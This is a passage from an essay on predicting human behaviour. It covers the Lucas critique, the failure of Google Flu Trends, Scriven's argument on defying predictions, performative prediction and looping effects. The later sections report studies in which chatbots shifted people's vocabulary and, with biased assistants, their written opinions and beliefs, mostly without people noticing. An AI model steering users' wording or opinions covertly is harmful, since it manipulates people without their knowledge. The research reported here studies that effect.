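For the permanent cut, the rule's predictions catch up slowly, reaching $592 in the second year and $834 in the fifth. The economist made no mistake in fitting the rule, which correctly described how people spent under the old tax system.

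Real taxpayers may not recalculate so thoroughly. The economist Blinder estimated that people treat a temporary tax change as half a normal tax change and half a pure windfall, though his estimate had a large standard error. In the example, the effect of the one-year cut would then be roughly $216, halfway between the two figures in the table. Both the old rule and a model in which everyone understood the policy perfectly would be badly wrong.

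Lucas also reworked a well-known study of tax credits for companies that buy equipment. The study had assumed that companies expected any credit to last. But a government that wants to revive a weak economy offers the credit for a limited time, so that companies will invest sooner. The ratio of the true effect to the study's estimate is

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ),

where r is the yearly cost of capital, δ is the yearly rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that a credit will begin next year if there is none now, and p is the chance that an existing credit will continue. Lucas took r as 0.14 and δ as 0.15. If a credit typically lasts one year and returns after five years without one, q is 0.2 and p is 0, and the true effect is about 4.5 times the estimate. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio if companies needed more than a year to adjust.

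His last example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. When prices rise unexpectedly, each seller may mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for her own goods, and produce more. Data from years with a steady average rate of inflation will show output rising with inflation. A government that raised inflation permanently would gain nothing from this, because sellers would come to expect the higher rate.

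In all three cases, people follow the same underlying rule of doing the best they can given what they expect. The relation between the recorded variables changes because people's expectations change, and those expectations are not recorded.

### Small and large worlds

Lucas's households know what the government will do, so they can work out a response. People often know much less. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, explain that Knight recognised two kinds of measurable risk. Some probabilities follow from how an object such as a die or a roulette wheel is made, and others come from counting past cases, as with rain or mortgage defaults. Mousavi and Gigerenzer widen the definition of uncertainty to include situations in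 which people do not know all their options or all the possible consequences.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, made a related distinction in 1954. In what he called a small world, such as a lottery, a person knows every situation that might occur and every consequence of each. Savage thought it would be ridiculous to apply his theory to planning a picnic, since nobody can list everything that might happen at one. He also excluded chess, which has fixed rules but about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for anyone to search. Situations where the list of possibilities is incomplete or changes unexpectedly are now called large worlds.

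Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, described in *Psychological AI* (2023), holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) points out that common ways of using AI in medicine assume such stability, even though a hospital's data can shift unexpectedly.

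Chess is one of Gigerenzer's main examples of a stable situation, although Savage had excluded it from his small worlds. Fixed rules therefore help the machine, even if nobody can list all the games. Gigerenzer counts human behaviour in general among the unstable problems, and cites predictions of reoffending and the Fragile Families Challenge. But those are predictions of how lives turn out, and they could fail even if people always responded to a given situation in the same way. AI systems now forecast world events about as well as superforecasters, which also counts against a strict reading of the principle, since the systems are complex and the world is unstable. But they look up the latest news, so they do not depend only on patterns in old data.

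### Predicting influenza from searches

Gigerenzer's main evidence is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries and chose 45 variables. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and over the following year its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Then swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009. The model had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, and its estimates were too low for months. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. The company closed the service in 2015, after two more revisions.

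Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses only last week's share of flu visits and predicts the same share for this week. They covered every week from March 2007 to August 2015 for which Google had published an estimate. The official agency revises its figures later, so they also ran the comparison with the figures as first released.

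| Average error | Last week's figure | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Final figures, in percentage points | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Final figures, as a share of the true value | 9% | 20% |
| First released figures, in percentage points | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| First released figures, as a share of the true value | 13% | 20% |

The rule's error was about half of Google's with the final figures and about two-thirds with the first released figures, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had at the time. A rule that repeated the figure from the same week a year earlier did far worse than either, with an error of 0.73 points, and missed the swine flu entirely.

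The simple rule and Google's original model used different information. The simple rule started from an official count only a week old, while Google's model estimated the level of flu from searches. A regression on the same official count did about as well as the simple rule, so the comparison mainly shows the value of a recent measurement, not a general advantage of simple rules when the world changes. A measurement also loses its value quickly. In another study that Gigerenzer describes, none of several complex models beat the latest figure at predicting flu-like illness one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was best at three or four weeks.

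Google's flu model depended on a regularity in human behaviour: people search for flu symptoms when they are ill. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that news reports may have disrupted this pattern by making healthy people curious. The same number of searches would then have indicated less illness. But someone might still have been able to predict the searches from the news, because looking up a disease after reading about it is also predictable behaviour.

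### What nobody can know in advance

In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* that the blogger ayjay quotes, the philosopher Karl Popper argues that the course of history is unpredictable in principle, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He infers that there can be no science of history that makes predictions as physics does.

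The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre included this argument in a list of four sources of unpredictability in his book *After Virtue*. Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, summarises all four. The examples are MacIntyre's own, except for the wheel, which he takes from Popper.

- **New ideas.** Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, he has to describe one, and so he has just invented it.
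- **Decisions not yet made.** People cannot predict a choice that they have still to make. An outside observer might predict it, but cannot predict the observer's own future choices or how those will affect everyone else.
- **Games.** People gain by misleading one another, and they often play several games at once. In a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, a fairly good player can win for the South, although General Lee lost. The player knows where the battle will take place and which units will join it. Lee did not know that this was going to be the battle.
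- **Chance.** Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and handed command to Ney, who made serious mistakes after having four horses shot from under him.

Chance mostly makes events unpredictable, rather than people's responses to them. A model of Ney would take the loss of his horses as given and predict only how he responded. Games make the responses themselves harder to predict, because a general who wants to surprise the enemy has to depart from his habits, though a model might still learn how often he does so. Predictions that influence people's behaviour raise a separate problem.

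New ideas are the most serious of the four sources of unpredictability for anyone modelling people. An invention creates situations that no record contains, and a new theory may change how someone responds to an old situation. MacIntyre also argues that nobody can predict which theorems mathematicians will prove, because no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical statement. This does not follow, since a program could predict many proofs correctly without being able to decide every statement. Popper's argument about the wheel does not depend on this claim about mathematics.

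MacIntyre grants that much of social life is still predictable. People have to schedule and coordinate what they do. Their behaviour shows statistical regularities even where nobody can explain them, and nature and social conditions affect their lives in regular ways. Schedules probably explain much of why the hour of the week predicted phone users' locations so well. That regularity would weaken if employers let everyone choose when and where to work, even if people were just as willing to follow their employers' instructions.

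### What people carry into new surroundings

People often take old habits into new situations, and some of those habits are ways of dealing with change. Gigerenzer imagines a parent deciding whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a neighbour's child was eaten by a crocodile in the river. Swimming still has the better long-run record, but the river has probably become more dangerous, so a sensible parent would choose the trees. A model fitted only to parents' earlier choices would wrongly predict swimming, while one that had learned how people react to alarming news would probably predict the trees, even if its examples included no crocodile attacks.

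Some experimental evidence supports this reply. BEAST-GB, which combined psychological theory with machine learning, predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not been trained on. Judges are also about as consistent in noisy laboratory tasks as in predictable ones, but this finding has limited relevance because noise with fixed probabilities is closer to Knight's risk than to a change in the world.

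A model can also predict change if it captures how people learn. Suppose an analyst expects oil to cost $60, and each month moves her estimate 40% of the way towards the latest price. If the price jumps to $100 and stays there, her next three estimates will be $76, $85.60 and $91.36. A model that had learned the 40% rule would predict all three, while one that had learned only that she says about $60 would miss by more each month. Her rule is the same as the households' weighted average of past incomes, with λ at 0.6.

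The learning rule may also change. If prices became much more erratic, the analyst would have good reason to move less than 40% towards each new price. A modeller would then have to know how she decides how fast to learn. Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to policies that followed a stable and well-understood rule. He saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts when a government acted case by case or tried to fool people, since nobody could then say what people would expect.

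Broad data give some protection against covariate shift, where people keep the same rule and only the situations change. If no situation becomes more than B times as common as it was in the record, a model's error rate can grow by at most a factor of B. Suppose crises made up 2% of the months in the record, and a model predicts analysts perfectly in quiet months but is wrong half the time in a crisis. Its error rate is then 1%. If half of all months become crises, B is 25 and the error rate rises to 25%. If crises had made up 20% of the record, the weakness would have been clear much sooner, and the model would have had more examples to learn from. But if there were no crises in the record, B is infinite and the bound is useless. Broad data also give no such guarantee against concept shift, because people may start to respond differently even to the most common situation.

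Language models have an advantage here because their training text comes from people who lived through many wars, recessions and epidemics. A situation missing from last year's data on analysts may resemble one that people wrote about decades ago.

### Tests across time

In *Predicting human behaviour* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford doubts that breadth is enough. Drawing on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, he distinguishes between a model recalling a response in its data, filling in a response between two known ones, and extending the pattern to a situation outside its data. Success at the first two tasks is not evidence of success at the third, which is what a pollster or a company launching a new product usually needs. Physicists can extrapolate because the same laws govern a kicked ball and a rocket. But people adapt to experience and differ from one another, so Stafford thinks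 observing their behaviour is of limited use for predicting what they will do in new circumstances without also knowing why they act as they do.

He adds that nobody can validate a model for a truly new situation, because there are no data from it. This is true of any particular future event, but researchers can simulate the problem by hiding a whole period or kind of situation from the model and testing it on that. Gigerenzer recommends something similar and warns that testing on a random sample from the same population creates a small world, in which a model may look far better than it will in use.

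Several of the models already described have passed a fairly mild test of this kind. The network that imitated fund managers did well in later quarters, but an average over three decades could hide a collapse in performance during a crisis. GPT-4 did well on survey experiments newer than its training data, but those experiments did not depend on a great change in how people lived. Chiron lost most of its lead over general models when the questions came from new domains, which fits Stafford's view that fitting the data helps less as situations become less familiar.

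The pandemic provided a harder test for models of disease. Gigerenzer describes a study that compared six types of model for making weekly forecasts of flu-like illness between February 2021 and May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern. The models were trained on data going back either to 2010 or only to January 2020. Exponential smoothing, the simplest, did best, and none of the others consistently beat using the latest figure as the forecast. The spread of disease depends on the viruses as well as on people's behaviour, so these results cannot show how much of the difficulty came from people.

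The oil analysts' forecasts would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could train one model on forecasts from before the war with Iran and another on forecasts made during it, then give both the wartime news and compare their predictions for later months of the war. If the prewar model did nearly as well as the wartime one, the analysts were still responding to news as they had before the war. If it did much worse, either the analysts had changed how they respond or the prewar forecasts covered too few crises for the model to learn from. Forecasts from earlier oil shocks could help distinguish these explanations.

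## How people change when they are predicted

The Lucas critique is about people who respond to a new policy, but people can also respond to a prediction of their own behaviour. If Reuters published a prediction of each oil analyst's forecast a week before she submitted it, she might copy the prediction to save work, or deliberately submit a different forecast. Comparing a prewar model of the analysts with a wartime one is therefore a clean test only if the analysts never see either model's predictions.

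### Someone determined to defy a prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that nobody could predict certain people, even by keeping the prediction secret from them. He had in mind someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between her best and worst options. An analyst like this, choosing whether to raise, hold or cut her forecast, could roll a die to decide, and the predictor would be right one time in three. She could still be modelled, since a model only has to get the probabilities right.

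Scriven thought a forecaster could defy a prediction without hearing it, by working it out herself. She needs to know everything the predictor knows about her, and to have enough computing power to draw the same conclusions before she chooses. If the information implies that she will raise her forecast, she will discover this and hold or cut it instead, so the information implied something false. True information therefore can't imply any prediction of her choice, even one the predictor keeps secret. According to Scriven, she can defeat probabilistic predictions too. If the predictor concludes that she raises her forecast 60% of the time, she can raise it 40% of the time. He did not think this refuted determinism, since something causes her choice and someone could explain it afterwards.

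Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument works only if both sides can finish their calculations. To predict the analyst, the predictor has to work out what her computer will do, and her computer is copying his calculation, so each needs more computing power as the other gets more. A predictor with perfect information who finishes must be right, but an analyst who finishes will prove him wrong, so they cannot both finish. For any predictor there may be an analyst he cannot predict, but another predictor with enough computing power may be able to predict her. Scriven needed an analyst whom no possible predictor could predict. Giving her unlimited time does not help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish.

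This reply seems right about what is possible in principle. In practice, poker players and generals sometimes come close to meeting Scriven's conditions. He advised a predictor with secret information to save it for an occasion when a lot is at stake, because acting on it reveals it. But most of the people in a model's training data did not know what anyone had predicted about them and had no wish to defy it.

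### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

People may react to a published forecast without wanting to defy it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent predicts that a driver with a terrible record will have another accident, and turns the driver down. The refusal leads the driver to take more care, which makes the prediction false. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

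Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, found a way round the problem. A forecaster who knows how people will react can publish the number that their reaction will make true. Suppose voters sympathise with candidates who seem to be losing, so that a candidate's share of the vote is

outcome = 0.6 − 0.4 × forecast.

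Suppose that when a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share f of the vote, people react to the forecast and she gets 0.6 − 0.4f. If the pollster forecasts 60%, she gets 36%. If the pollster forecasts 36%, she gets 45.6%. The forecast is correct only if f = 0.6 − 0.4f, which gives f = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. A forecast that still matches the result after people react to it is called a fixed point.

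A fixed point always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between outcome and forecast must be zero somewhere.

Scriven objected that voters' reactions to a forecast can change abruptly, most plausibly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote if the poll puts her at 50% or below, and 45% if it puts her any higher. Every forecast up to 50% is too low and every higher one is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. The pollster also has to know how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. Scriven pointed out that a single rich voter could find out the same things and spoil the result. *On the predictability of economic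 events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. Our pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or a number slightly above it. The candidate would get 55% half the time and 45% the other half, so the pollster's forecasts would be right on average, though each would miss by about five points. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that are right on average, even within many different groups of people, without knowing in advance how people react.

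Forecasts like these can still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. Random forecasts around 50% are right on average, but their squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. If the forecaster said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. The forecaster can therefore get a much lower error by steering people towards one outcome than by making forecasts that are right on average.

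### Retraining a model on people it has influenced

Performative prediction, or prediction that changes the behaviour it predicts, is now a branch of machine learning. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses the model θ. The model's error in use is

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ).

In ordinary supervised learning, the data do not depend on θ. When they do, developers usually respond by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data and repeating the process:

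θ_(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the least curvature of the loss, which has to be curved enough to have a clear minimum. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the model or the data. For a pollster who minimises squared error, γ/β is 1. In the example with the fixed point at 43%, ε is 0.4, so the condition holds. If he starts at 60% and keeps publishing the latest result as his next forecast, he publishes 36%, 45.6%, 41.8% and 43.3%, and each forecast is 0.4 times as far from the fixed point as the one before. When the reaction to a forecast jumps, retraining can go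 back and forth for ever. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same algebra works for a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. Say the bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. Each point it adds to a group's forecast raises the interest rate, and so adds 0.2 points to that group's default rate. Each point it takes off has the opposite effect. The distance of the forecasts from 50% is then

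- μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model
- μ/(1 − 2ε) for the best model,

with μ and ε both equal to 0.2. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and they are exactly right. The best forecasts are 83% and 17%, although only 77% of the risky group and 23% of the safe group then default. Their average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because they push both groups closer to certainty. A bank that cared only about its error would therefore have a reason to make risky borrowers riskier.

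If people react only weakly to predictions and the loss is suitably curved, the stable and best models are close together. In general they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can be stable without being the best, and vice versa.

### Looping effects

The mathematics of performative prediction assumes that using the same model twice has the same effect both times. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" that can break this assumption. People, unlike quarks, can learn how experts classify them, for example through a medical diagnosis, and may then think and act differently. The experts then have to revise the classification, which may change people again.

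One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the late twentieth century, patients came to understand their troubles in its terms and reported more and more personalities. Clinicians changed their account of the disorder to match. Because of this concept shift, a model trained on the early patients would have predicted the later ones badly. But looping need not make people permanently harder to predict, since they may settle into the behaviour others expect of them.

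### How AI is changing what people write and say

A small loop of this kind may have formed around the word "delve". Early versions of ChatGPT overused it and other words such as "intricate", and these words became more common in academic papers. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that they began to decline in scientific abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had named them as signs of AI. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think writers went on using AI but avoided the words that might give them away.

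*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, casts doubt on this explanation. Eleven of 17 typical AI words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those eleven were below their old level by 2026, but other typical words did not decline. Newer models also use the well-known words less, which could account for much of the later decline. Avoidance better explains the drop in April 2024, which came before a new model was released in May. Less conspicuous changes have continued. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, finds that emphatic words kept becoming more common and qualifying words rarer while the well-known AI words declined.

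Speech is better evidence than writing that people themselves have changed, because someone can paste "delve" into a paper without ever adopting the word. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; revised version to April 2026) analysed 824,634 episodes of unscripted podcasts. It estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. It later fell to 15% below the expected level, while "meticulous" and "boast" remained above theirs. The rise in "delve" was only 9% in a general sample of podcasts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift towards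 AI's vocabulary in unscripted speech, but it found no significant rise in "delve" and could not rule out that the words would have spread without AI.

Yakura and colleagues tested the cause directly by having 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot they had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's wording, though the test covered only a few minutes.

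AI can also change the opinions people express. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. Some of the unchanged paragraphs may already have been accurate. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But people chose how heavily to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

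Their other experiment avoids this problem. They gave three language models 86 student essays written before ChatGPT, together with an expert's comments on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students had made small changes in many different directions, while the models all made large changes in much the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant judge and elaborate its suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. It also cites experiments in which biased assistants changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards.

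### Whether this makes people easier to predict

Future models will learn from language that earlier models have influenced. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 and had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024. Models' frequent use of words like "delve" seems to have come from training on human feedback. People's ratings may therefore shape a model's vocabulary, which spreads into people's speech and then into the next model's training data. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language no longer gives training a reference point independent of models.

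In the short run, this should make people easier to predict for anyone who knows what has influenced them. People in the picture game who had to choose between the two synonyms chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Because the researchers had picked that word at random, only someone who knew which word it was could use this to predict people's choices better than chance. Outside the laboratory, a few companies' models reach more than a billion people and tend to push them in similar directions, which should reduce the variety in what they write. It is still an inference that this makes people easier to predict, because these studies mostly count words and compare essays and do not test how well a model predicts people.

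But older records become a worse guide. A model trained on speech from before ChatGPT would have failed to predict the rise of "delve", as would one trained in early 2024 its fall. People's writing also reveals less about them if they often accept an AI's paragraph unchanged. A model might then predict a woman's next post very well and still be wrong about what she would say to a friend. If all thirty oil analysts began drafting their forecasts with the same AI system, their answers would probably become easier to predict, until an update to the system changed all their habits in the same month.
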